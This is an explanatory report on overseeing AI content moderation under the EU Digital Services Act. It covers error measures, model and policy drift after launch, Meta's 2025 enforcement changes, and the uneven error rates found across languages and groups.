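# Overseeing AI content moderation: assessment before launch and auditing during use

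## How platforms moderate content with AI and who can check it

Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a platform's own rules and deciding what to do about them. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms (Council of the European Union, 2022), it includes any measure that affects how available or visible a post is, such as deleting it or pushing it down the feed.

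Platforms automated parts of content moderation long before the current generation of AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, traces the history from spam filters and keyword lists, through tools that recognise known terrorist and child-abuse files, to 2017, when Facebook (now Meta) described its use of AI to identify and remove violent extremist posts. When the pandemic suddenly cut the human moderation workforce in 2020, platforms relied more on automation, and this change became permanent.

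Most recently, platforms have turned to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors for enforcement. In June, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI already did half of the company's content review and that the share would grow by the end of the year.

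Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well its AI moderation works. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November that the new systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, while shrunken teams try to keep pace. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts come from inside the company, and both could be true, because average performance can improve while performance in one language gets worse.

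Is assessing likely harms before launch enough to oversee a moderation system whose models, rules and users keep changing afterwards? If not, what do later measurement, independent audits, outside tests and public disclosure add?

### One post, from rule to appeal

Suppose a user uploads a photo of pills with a price and a string of emoji. The platform's policy staff have already written a rule against selling illegal drugs, with guidance on harder cases. Every later step in moderation is an attempt to apply that rule and guidance to millions of posts a day.

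Matching is the check that needs the least computing power. Software reduces the photo to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files that people have already judged to break the rules. This works well for copies of known material, but it can't detect new material such as this photo.

Next comes a trained classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to score how likely a post is to break a rule, on a scale from 0 to 1. To turn that score into a decision, the platform has to choose a threshold, the score above which it acts. It may well choose two, for instance removing posts automatically above 0.95 and looking more closely at those between 0.70 and 0.95. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the weaknesses of older classifiers. People must label thousands of examples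 by hand, which is slow, and the resulting models often miss sarcasm, cultural context and coded language. When the rule changes, the platform generally needs to collect new labels and retrain the model.

The photo's score of 0.82 sends it for closer review by a human or, increasingly, a language model. The language model takes the written policy as input along with the post, and can return a verdict with an explanation. Staff can change what the model enforces by editing the policy text. According to Kath and colleagues, running such a model on every post is often too slow and expensive for a large platform, so platforms typically reserve it for borderline cases that smaller models handle badly.

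A platform's moderation decisions depend on its choice of model as well as the wording of the rule, so switching models can change those decisions even if the rule stays the same. In experiments that the survey cites, some older language models labelled too few messages as abusive, while others, which their developers had tuned to be cautious, labelled too many. The models erred in the same direction across several datasets and ways of phrasing the instructions.

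If the platform decides that the photo is a violation and removes it, EU law requires the platform to send the user a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must explain what it did, which facts and which law or rule it relied on, and whether automated tools found the post or made the decision. The platform also files a copy, without personal data, in a public database run by the European Commission.

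The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. A person who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain, so appeals can correct under-removal as well as over-removal. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and may not rely on automation alone. If the user still disagrees, an independent dispute body can hear the case, but it cannot bind the platform. These rules guarantee human involvement only on appeal, so if the user never appeals, the post may have been moderated without a person looking at it.

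Reviewers' decisions and appeal outcomes can serve as labelled examples for the next version of the classifier. The system learns new slang and sales tricks this way, but errors also persist, because a wrongful removal that nobody contests can enter the training data as a correct one.

The models, thresholds, written rules and human review together make up an *adaptive moderation system*. Any of them can change after launch, and a change in one affects the others. For example, a lower threshold sends more posts to reviewers, who then have less time for each.

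### Counting the errors

Four measures describe how well such a system performs, and people often confuse them. The table gives invented counts for one million posts.

| | Breaks the rules | Follows the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform acts | 4,000 | 400 | 4,400 |
| Platform leaves it up | 1,000 | 994,600 | 995,600 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

*Precision* is the share of posts the system acted on that broke the rules, here 4,000 of 4,400, or about 91%. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system acted on, here 4,000 of 5,000, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless posts that the system acted on, here 400 of 995,000, or 0.04%. *Prevalence* is the share of all posts that break the rules, here 5,000 in a million, or 0.5%.

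The same 400 wrongful removals are 9% of everything the platform removed but 0.04% of everything users posted. Meta has published figures of both kinds. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that, in the quarter for which the company first published precision, it incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of hundreds of billions of pieces of content. That sounds far better, but 0.1% of even 100 billion items is 100 million, so there could still have been a great many wrongful removals.

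Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the platform in the table raised its threshold, it might act on only 3,000 of the rule-breaking posts and 100 of the harmless ones. Precision would rise to about 97% and recall would fall to 60%. The company could announce the higher precision as progress, but users would be exposed to another 1,000 harmful posts, so precision alone cannot show whether a system has improved.

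Precision is also easier to measure than recall. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company samples content it has acted on and has people label each item again. Measuring recall requires checking content the platform did not act on. In the table, only about one in a thousand of those posts breaks the rules, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain one violation on average, and often none.

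Large platforms usually measure prevalence in views rather than posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest (2026), defines it as the fraction of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. Meta's reason for using such a measure is that one violating post may reach a million people or nobody. If the million posts in the table drew 100 million views and the 1,000 missed posts drew 300,000 of those, prevalence by views would be 0.3%. One missed post that went viral could double that figure while barely changing precision and recall.

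A fifth number, the proactive rate, appears often in company statements, and readers can easily infer too much from it. It is the share of removed content that the platform's own systems found before anyone reported it. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reports that the rate for hate speech on Facebook rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but acknowledges that it doesn't show what the company missed. A system that found ten posts and missed ten thousand would score 100% if users reported none of the posts it missed.

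All these measures depend on somebody's judgement of what broke the rules. Meta may have two people label the same item in its precision samples, with a third to break ties, but judgements can still shift. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affect how people label the samples. Anyone who checks a moderation system therefore has to ask who labelled the sample as well as what the results were.

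### Who checks, and when

Writers on AI oversight often contrast impact assessments with audits, which combines two separate questions: when the check happens and who makes it. Platforms usually conduct impact assessments themselves before launch, while independent parties usually conduct audits during use. Someone who prefers audits might therefore want more recent evidence, a more disinterested examiner, or both. In *The Oversight of Content Moderation by AI*, Nahmias and Perel (2021) wanted both. They called for repeated internal assessments, and for external auditing because self-assessment alone could not suffice.

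| | Before launch | During use |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | Pre-deployment assessment, internal testing | Monitoring, repeated assessment, disclosure |
| An independent party | External review before release | Audit, continuous auditing, outside tests |

A *pre-deployment assessment* is a documented study of the harm a system may do and how to limit it. *Monitoring* is the platform's own repeated measurement of the live system. An *audit* is an examination by a party independent of the platform, and *continuous auditing* repeats that examination often enough to catch changes between yearly reviews. In an *outside test*, researchers or journalists probe the live service, for example by posting test content and recording what happens to it. Disclosure is in the platform's row because the platform compiles and publishes the figures, though its main use is to let people in the other row check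 the platform's moderation.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a new model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only once it has consistently done better than current methods. After launch, staff track accuracy and watch for unexpected changes in performance. This is a serious programme on paper, and Meta has advantages that no outsider can match because it holds all the data and can fix a fault the same day. But it also picks the benchmarks, labels the samples and decides what to publish. Since March 2026 Meta has said that it also uses AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, so automated tools now help to measure what other automated tools have missed.

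For a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled false positives at Meta. Assessors working before launch could at most have warned that bugs happen. Detecting the increase required measuring the live system, and the public learned of it from Meta itself, in a March 2026 report.

The DSA imposes duties in several of these cells. The heaviest duties apply to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

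| Article | Who | Duty | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Online intermediaries, except most small firms | Publish a report on moderation, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | At least yearly |
| 24 | Online platforms, except most small firms | Add figures on disputes and suspensions to that report; send statements of reasons to the public database | Yearly for the report; without undue delay for the statements |
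| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess systemic risks, including those from algorithmic systems | At least yearly, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks | Ongoing |
| 37 | Very large platforms, at their own expense | Undergo an independent audit of compliance | At least yearly |
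| 40 | Very large platforms | Give regulators and vetted researchers access to data | On request |
| 42 | Very large platforms | Publish moderation reports, and reports on risks, countermeasures and audits | Every six months for moderation reports; after each audit for the rest |

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, platforms assess themselves. According to legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, providers must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this every year, so the DSA's version of an impact assessment covers a system during use as well as at launch.

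Article 37 requires independent auditors to check whether platforms comply with the law's obligations. This is broader than checking a model's error rate, and an audit need not include measuring that rate. The European Commission requires auditors to reach "reasonable" assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence that they have missed no misstatement. Articles 15, 24 and 42 require platforms to disclose information, and Article 40 gives researchers access to data for their own tests. Article 15 does not specify which measure of error a platform must report, so the invented platform above could honestly report either 9% or 0.04%.

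None of these articles gives an outsider a say before a platform switches on a new model. One current arrangement comes close to doing so, but it depends on access granted by the company rather than a duty under the DSA. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that the Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has had early, confidential access to the deployment of Meta's language-model system. The Board will use that access to develop guidance for the whole industry. It has also called for independent oversight during the transition and for enough data to assess performance accurately, but its own confidential access does not give anyone else that data.

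## How a moderation system changes after launch

The error rate that a platform measures before launch depends on the moderation system, the mix of posts that users upload, and the correct decision for each post. All of these can change afterwards. To keep them apart, write fₜ(x) for the system's decision on a post x at time t, pₜ(x) for the share of posts at that time that are like x, and yₜ(x) for the correct decision under the rules then in force. The expected share of wrong decisions is

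E(t) = Σ pₜ(x) · 1[fₜ(x) ≠ yₜ(x)]

The sum runs over all possible posts, and the last factor is 1 when the decision is wrong and 0 when it is right. A test before launch estimates this error for one version of the system, one sample of posts and one set of labels.

*Drift* is any later change in the system's behaviour or its errors. The platform can cause drift by changing fₜ. Drift can also occur when the content or its meaning changes, and statisticians divide this kind into the types below. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of toxic comments, discusses these types.

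| Type of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in input (covariate shift) | The kinds of posts, pₜ | The correct decision for any given post | A football tournament fills the platform with match slang |
| Change in prevalence (label shift) | The share of posts that break the rules | What violating and harmless posts look like | A large group of scammers leaves |
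| Change in meaning (concept drift) | The correct decision for a given post, yₜ | The post itself | An everyday word becomes an insult |

Editing a rule changes which moderation decisions are correct, just as a change in the meaning of users' words does.

A change in prevalence can make a system look much worse although it treats every kind of post exactly as before. Take a system with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and let the share of posts that break the rules fall from 5% to 0.5%. For 100,000 posts, the counts are:

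| | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 5,000 | 500 |
| Of these, removed (90%) | 4,500 | 450 |
| Harmless posts | 95,000 | 99,500 |
| Of these, removed (1%) | 950 | 995 |
| Precision | 4,500 of 5,450 = 83% | 450 of 1,445 = 31% |

Precision equals recall × prevalence, divided by the sum of recall × prevalence and false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence). The total number of wrong decisions in the example falls from 1,450 to 1,045 because there are fewer violations to miss, but most people who now receive a removal notice have done nothing wrong. To return to 83% precision without losing recall, the platform would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.1%.

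For hate speech, the lower prevalence is more realistic. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful, on average across eight languages. At that prevalence, none of the detectors they tested had a threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. The language model GPT-5.1 could find most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones.

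### Changes that the platform makes

Engineers retrain classifiers because old ones get worse, and each retraining can change many decisions at once. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) shows this pattern on data from online forums, though the task was not moderation. A classifier trained only once got gradually worse over the weeks, while one retrained every 13 weeks improved abruptly each time.

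An update that reduces one type of error may increase another. Xin and colleagues trained a classifier on one collection of toxic comments and tested it on a harder collection of hate speech. Updating it with 800 selected examples raised recall from 71% to 85%, but their reported accuracy figures imply that the false-positive rate also rose, from about 63% to about 71%. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a paper on maintaining models in live use, warns that what looks like drift may be corrupted data, in which case retraining only makes the model worse by fitting it to the corruption.

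Moving a threshold is quicker than retraining because it needs no new labels. The platform's engineers know when they retrain a model or move a threshold, but outsiders learn of these changes later, if at all, and often in vague terms. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) attributed a fall in nudity on Facebook and Instagram, and a rise in graphic violence on Instagram, to "adjustments" in the company's detection technology. That could mean a retrained model, a moved threshold or something else, and readers learned of it roughly two months after the quarter ended.

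Editing a rule changes the correct decision for some existing posts. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app. Expert moderators labelled 50,000 posts for hostility between men and women, on a four-level scale from safe to high-risk. They then applied a revised policy with new exceptions, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts. A model the researchers had fine-tuned for the task averaged 77% precision and 77% recall across the four levels under the original policy, but 65% and 66% under the revised one.

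When a language model works from the written policy, it applies any edit at once. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that such models are also sensitive to the structure and formatting of the prompt that contains the policy, so an edit meant only to tidy the text may change decisions. Platforms announce some changes to their rules. In March 2026, for example, Meta said it would remove QAnon and Antifa content when it appeared with signs of a threat. But a platform can reword a prompt without announcing it, and even the staff who reworded it won't know which decisions have changed until they measure them.

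A moderation system that uses another company's language model can also change when that company updates the model. The supplier knows about the update first. The platform may know the date of the update but not how it affects the moderation of its own posts, and users may not know that another company supplies the model.

Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest how large the effect could be. In their system, a language model condenses each post into a structured summary, and a fixed procedure compares the summary with past cases. The researchers changed only the model. The system failed to recognise about 14% of safe posts as safe with GPT-6.1 Sol, and about 17% with Qwen-3.8-Max. These models come from different suppliers, so an ordinary update of one model may matter less. However, results varied even without an update. When the researchers ran the same model five times on the same posts,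 the five most similar past cases changed for 8% to 23% of posts, depending on the model and the type of post.

### Changes that come from users, events and feedback

The words users choose, and what they mean by them, change after a moderation system launches. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. *HALTT* (2026), a dictionary of hateful words, records more than a century of such changes in meaning. The people who use a word, and those it is aimed at, know its new meaning before the platform does. The platform finds out from user reports, appeals or its own samples, and by then the classifier may have been misclassifying posts that use the word for months.

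To test how new words affect models, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word with the same meaning. The correct label should have stayed the same, but 6 of the 20 models they tested gave a different label for more than 10% of the sentences. GPT-4o did so for 9%, and Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier, for 3%.

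Sudden events can change the topics, prevalence and meaning of posts within days. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) trained classifiers on German newspaper comments from before the COVID-19 pandemic and found that they did much worse on comments written during it. Everyone knows about an event of that size, so any delay is in the platform's response. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (2025) describes such a delay during the UK riots in the summer of 2024. Meta designated the country a high-risk location on 6 August. By then, users had already published the three posts in the Board's cases, which all advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims, and Meta had left them up.

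The system's own decisions can also change it, because classifiers help choose which posts reviewers label for the next version. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. If reviewers looked only at those tweets, they would never label the other half, and the next classifier would learn mainly from the kinds of hate the last one could already find.

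Language models may strengthen this effect. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company began using them in early 2025 to remove posts from review queues when the models classified the posts, with high confidence, as breaking no rule. This leaves reviewers more time for likely violations, but they see fewer of the posts on which they might have disagreed with the model. Some developers now also train classifiers on labels produced by language models. Kath and colleagues cite a study of media bias in which such classifiers performed about as well as those trained on human labels. But a language model's consistent mistakes can pass into the classifier through those labels.

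Human labels aren't a fixed standard either. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites research showing that people's judgements of abusive language shift between labelling sessions and depend on working conditions. Feedback is the hardest of these changes to notice, because the posts that would reveal it are missing from the data the platform collects. It may go unnoticed until someone checks a random sample of posts the system didn't flag.

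### How quickly detectors go out of date

Researchers usually train a classifier on a random sample of their posts and test it on the rest. The training and test posts then come from the same weeks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier will work next year. Justen and colleagues instead tested on comments written after the training data, and found that performance could degrade quickly as that data aged. According to *HALTT*, studies of hate-speech classifiers have consistently found sharp drops in performance when the test posts are far in time from the training posts. Recent results are more mixed.

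Xin and colleagues found little loss in performance when they trained a small classifier on earlier comments from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news sites, and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. They had set the threshold to reach 85% recall, and recall on the later comments was 84.5%. The share of all comments that were toxic but missed rose by 1.2 percentage points. However, the gap in time was short, and about half of the test comments were toxic, far more than on a real platform. The overall vocabulary hardly changed, so a platform that monitored only the general mix of words would have missed a rise of 3 percentage points in attacks on people's identity.

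The results in *Hatevolution* seem at first to show the opposite. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested their 20 models on English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, using F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. GPT-4o, the best model overall, scored 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 but only 0.60 on those from 2022, while its score on non-hateful posts stayed at about 0.74. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on older word associations.

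But F1 also falls when hateful posts become rarer, because precision falls. The hateful share of the sample appears to have fallen from about 50% in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. This estimate comes from one small model in the study that never correctly identified a hateful post, using its scores on the non-hateful ones. Given those shares, GPT-4o's recall works out at about 81% in both years, and its false-positive rate rises from about 31% to 36%. If neither rate had changed, its F1 would still have dropped to about 0.63. Most of the apparent ageing therefore came from the falling share of hateful posts. GPT-4o was also not outdated in the usual sense, because its training data ran to October 2023, after the last of the posts.

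*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) covers a longer period, with 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. A model trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 had an F1 of 0.81 to 0.91 on the tweets from 2020 to 2022, but only 0.57 to 0.65 on those from 2013 to 2015. This tests the model on older posts, whereas a platform needs its model to work on future ones. The early tweets may also be harder to classify, since GPT-5, which the researchers had not trained for the task, scored 0.51 to 0.60 on them and 0.70 to 0.91 on those from the latest three years.

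Training on tweets from all ten years gave steadier results, with an overall F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on recent tweets. Models trained on a single year did worse, even on tweets from that same year, but they had only a tenth as much training data. So a platform that retrains its classifier may do better to keep the old examples when it adds new ones.

How quickly a detector's performance declines seems to depend a good deal on the data. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) found larger declines on datasets that covered a longer period or that researchers had collected by searching for keywords, especially keywords tied to an event. In its experiments, the performance of language models and classifiers adapted to the subject declined less.

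A language model that works from a written policy seems to cope better with rule changes than a fine-tuned model. In Lu and colleagues' test, a language model that received the policy but no task-specific training lost about 4 percentage points of precision and recall when the policy changed, against 11 to 12 for the fine-tuned model. But it fell from only 50% on both measures to 46%, so the fine-tuned model was still clearly better after the change. The researchers' own system, which compares each post with past cases, did best and lost only 1 to 2 points. It adapted without retraining because moderators had relabelled the past cases under the new policy.

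The language model in that test, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was far from the strongest available, and newer models may well perform better at the start. Meta reports that using language models to close gaps in enforcement reduced the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Still, a written policy helps with a new insult only if the model can already recognize the word or staff add it to the policy. It also does not prevent precision from falling when violations become rarer.

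### Meta's change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would change its automated enforcement to make fewer mistakes. eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, as saying that scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes and too much content being censored". Automated systems would now focus on illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would rely more on user reports for less severe ones.

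Meta switched off systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them. At the same time, it raised the thresholds of others and in some cases required several layers of review before removing a post. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. It reported that mistakes in the US had halved by the end of March 2025. By August, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), they had fallen by more than 75%.

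Removals also fell steeply. According to eMarketer, removals for hateful conduct across Facebook and Instagram fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025. Actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million over the same period.

Free-speech advocates and groups that campaign against online hate judged the change differently. EFF (2025) was encouraged that Meta had recognised how many mistakes automated flagging caused, and hoped the lighter restrictions would apply to all subjects, including LGBTQ+ content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. After the first figures came out, SMEX, a digital-rights group, argued that Meta was making fewer mistakes partly because it was looking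 for fewer violations. Social Media Today, a trade publication, added that less enforcement would let more harmful content through.

The critics are right that a platform that removes half as many posts will make about half as many mistakes, even if its decisions are no more accurate. Precision is a better test because it doesn't depend directly on the number of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The estimate for December 2024 implies 80% to 90%, so Meta's decisions probably became somewhat more accurate as well as fewer, although the company may not have measured the two figures the same way.

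The closest published measure of the violations that Meta now missed is prevalence, which stayed about level for most types of violation in the first quarter after the change. Bullying and harassment rose slightly on Facebook, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The worst forecasts did not come true, at least on Meta's figures, but averages across the whole platform could hide larger increases in particular countries or in violations against particular groups.

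Meta could also have assessed this change in advance, since it chose both the change and the date. The Oversight Board found that Meta had announced the change hastily and had published nothing about whether it had first examined the effects on human rights. The Board called on Meta to assess, while the changes were rolling out, whether less automated detection could have uneven consequences, especially in countries in crisis.

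Later figures show how hard it is to isolate the effect of such a change afterwards. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the clearest case:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased further | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
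| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affect how people label the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured share roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta's explanations involve the system, the content and the method of measurement, and each may be correct. But because the company changed its enforcement and its labelling in the same year, outsiders can't tell from these figures alone how much more graphic violence people saw as a result of the January 2025 decision.

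## How errors differ by language, place and context

An average can hide a serious failure even when nothing about the system is changing. Suppose a platform makes 95% of its decisions in one language, where 2% are wrong, and 5% in another, where 30% are wrong. The overall error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.9% + 1.5% = 3.4%

The smaller language accounts for 44% of all the mistakes, which the overall error rate of 3.4% doesn't show. The overall rate can also stay level while errors in the smaller language become much more common. If the two languages' error rates had been 2.8% and 15% a year earlier, the overall rate would have been 3.4% then as well.

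Gaps like this arise partly because models have less training data in some languages, and also because the correct decision can depend on facts that the model never receives.

### One word with two meanings

Nahmias and Perel give the example of the word "dyke", which may be hate speech when used to attack a woman. But a lesbian who posts a photo of herself with the hashtag #dyke to denounce homophobia is reclaiming the word. Facebook became known for wrongly deleting posts that contained it. Nahmias and Perel argue that a platform could examine its rules and methods before launch and still fail to anticipate such a risk to a marginalised group.

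A classifier that receives only the words of a post has to treat identical posts alike, whether they reclaim a slur or attack someone with it. A hypothetical phrase might reclaim a slur in 70% of the posts that consist only of that phrase and attack someone in the other 30%. Removing all of these posts would be wrong 70% of the time, and leaving them all up would be wrong 30% of the time. Retraining the classifier or changing its threshold cannot bring the error rate on these posts below 30%. To do better, the system needs more information, such as the photo, the thread or who is speaking to whom.

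Human reviewers have the same difficulty. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) describes an Instagram post that showed slurs used against LGBTQ+ Arabs. Meta removed the post, but the Oversight Board overturned the removal because the user had not meant to incite hatred. Boicel adds that members of a group may disagree about which words they have reclaimed, so a test may have no agreed answer to measure against.

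Quotation causes similar mistakes, because a journalist who reports a threat repeats the words of the person who made it. Tonneau and colleagues examined harmless tweets that had received high hate scores and found that some quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it. Rudeness caused more errors. Among the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets, 38% were offensive but attacked no protected group.

Local law and politics also affect what counts as a violation. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) asked experts in six Southeast Asian countries to list protected groups, using national legislation as a guide. People living with HIV are on the lists for the Philippines and Vietnam but not on those for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. An insult aimed at people living with HIV could therefore count as hate speech in the Philippines but not in Thailand.

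The Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", caused a dispute over moderation. Meta treated it as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous people and organisations, although speakers don't always use it approvingly. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta narrowed its ban on the word in July 2024, on the Oversight Board's advice.

### Errors in both directions at five commercial services

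Many websites buy or borrow their moderation models from other companies. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five services that provide such models, using about five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four collections of labelled English texts and compared results for eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people.

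In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments (long, explicit) | HateXplain (short, explicit) | SBIC (implicit, written by people) | ToxiGen (implicit, partly machine-written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
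| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective API | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

(The 33% for OpenAI on ToxiGen may be a misprint, since the accuracy that Hartmann and colleagues report for the same test implies about 54%.)

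Perspective API did well on Civil Comments, a dataset published by its developer, Jigsaw, but missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen. A company that tests its model on familiar data can report a good result in good faith even though the model performs poorly for customers whose users write differently.

Thresholds explain part of the difference. When Perspective API scored one hateful and one harmless text from ToxiGen, the hateful one scored higher about 83% of the time, but most of the hateful texts still fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have flagged more of the harmless texts in HateXplain, 42% of which were already flagged. No single threshold therefore works well for a website with both kinds of post.

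The services also treated groups differently. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 harmless ones. To test whether the group names themselves were the cause, Hartmann and colleagues replaced them with the names of dominant groups and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. The bias was small for women and Black people, and for Latinx people it was mostly reversed.

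Relying on such words leads to both false alarms and missed hate speech. The services flagged harmless descriptions of minorities, replies to hate speech, and reclaimed slurs such as "dyke". They missed hate that named no group or contained pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health". They were especially likely to miss hateful texts about disabled, Asian and Latinx people.

These rates don't apply directly to a live platform. About half of the test texts were hateful, and many of the harmless ones mentioned minorities, which made them harder to classify than ordinary posts. The companies may also have changed their services since 2024. But because every service received the same texts, the audit is good evidence that error rates depend heavily on what people write and whom they write about.

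### Less common languages, dialects and mixtures

Hartmann and colleagues tested only English, the language with the most training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research on other languages. In one project, AfriHate, native speakers labelled hate speech and abuse in fifteen African languages, and model performance depended strongly on the language.

Many people mix languages within a sentence or write one language in the script of another. Classifiers that work well on Hindi and on English may still fail on a post that combines the two. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, labelled examples of such speech are still scarce, and most safety evaluations contain none. A platform that reports results by language may have no category for these posts.

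Translating everything into English first, to get around the shortage of data, can make detection worse. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026), a study of hateful memes in several languages, found that machine translation did so in all the models tested, large and small, because it removed context that the models needed.

Ng and colleagues tested models for specific weaknesses in detecting hate speech in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They wrote pairs of similar sentences, such as one that uses a swear word to attack a group and another that uses one to complain about babies crying on a plane. The models were least accurate in Tagalog. Slang was the hardest test, and the models also had trouble with implicit hate and with replies that condemned hate.

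Scarce data doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. In Tonneau and colleagues' study of eight languages on Twitter, detectors did worst in the non-European languages, as one would expect. But they also did worse in English than in several other European languages, even though English generally has more resources. So a platform can't safely infer its error rate in a language from the amount of training data it has.

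### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. The Oversight Board later called for an independent examination of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022.

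BSR found that Meta wrongly removed content and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user, and the evidence indicated that it missed more violations in Hebrew. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking reviewers in the weeks before the crisis. The number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in both languages.

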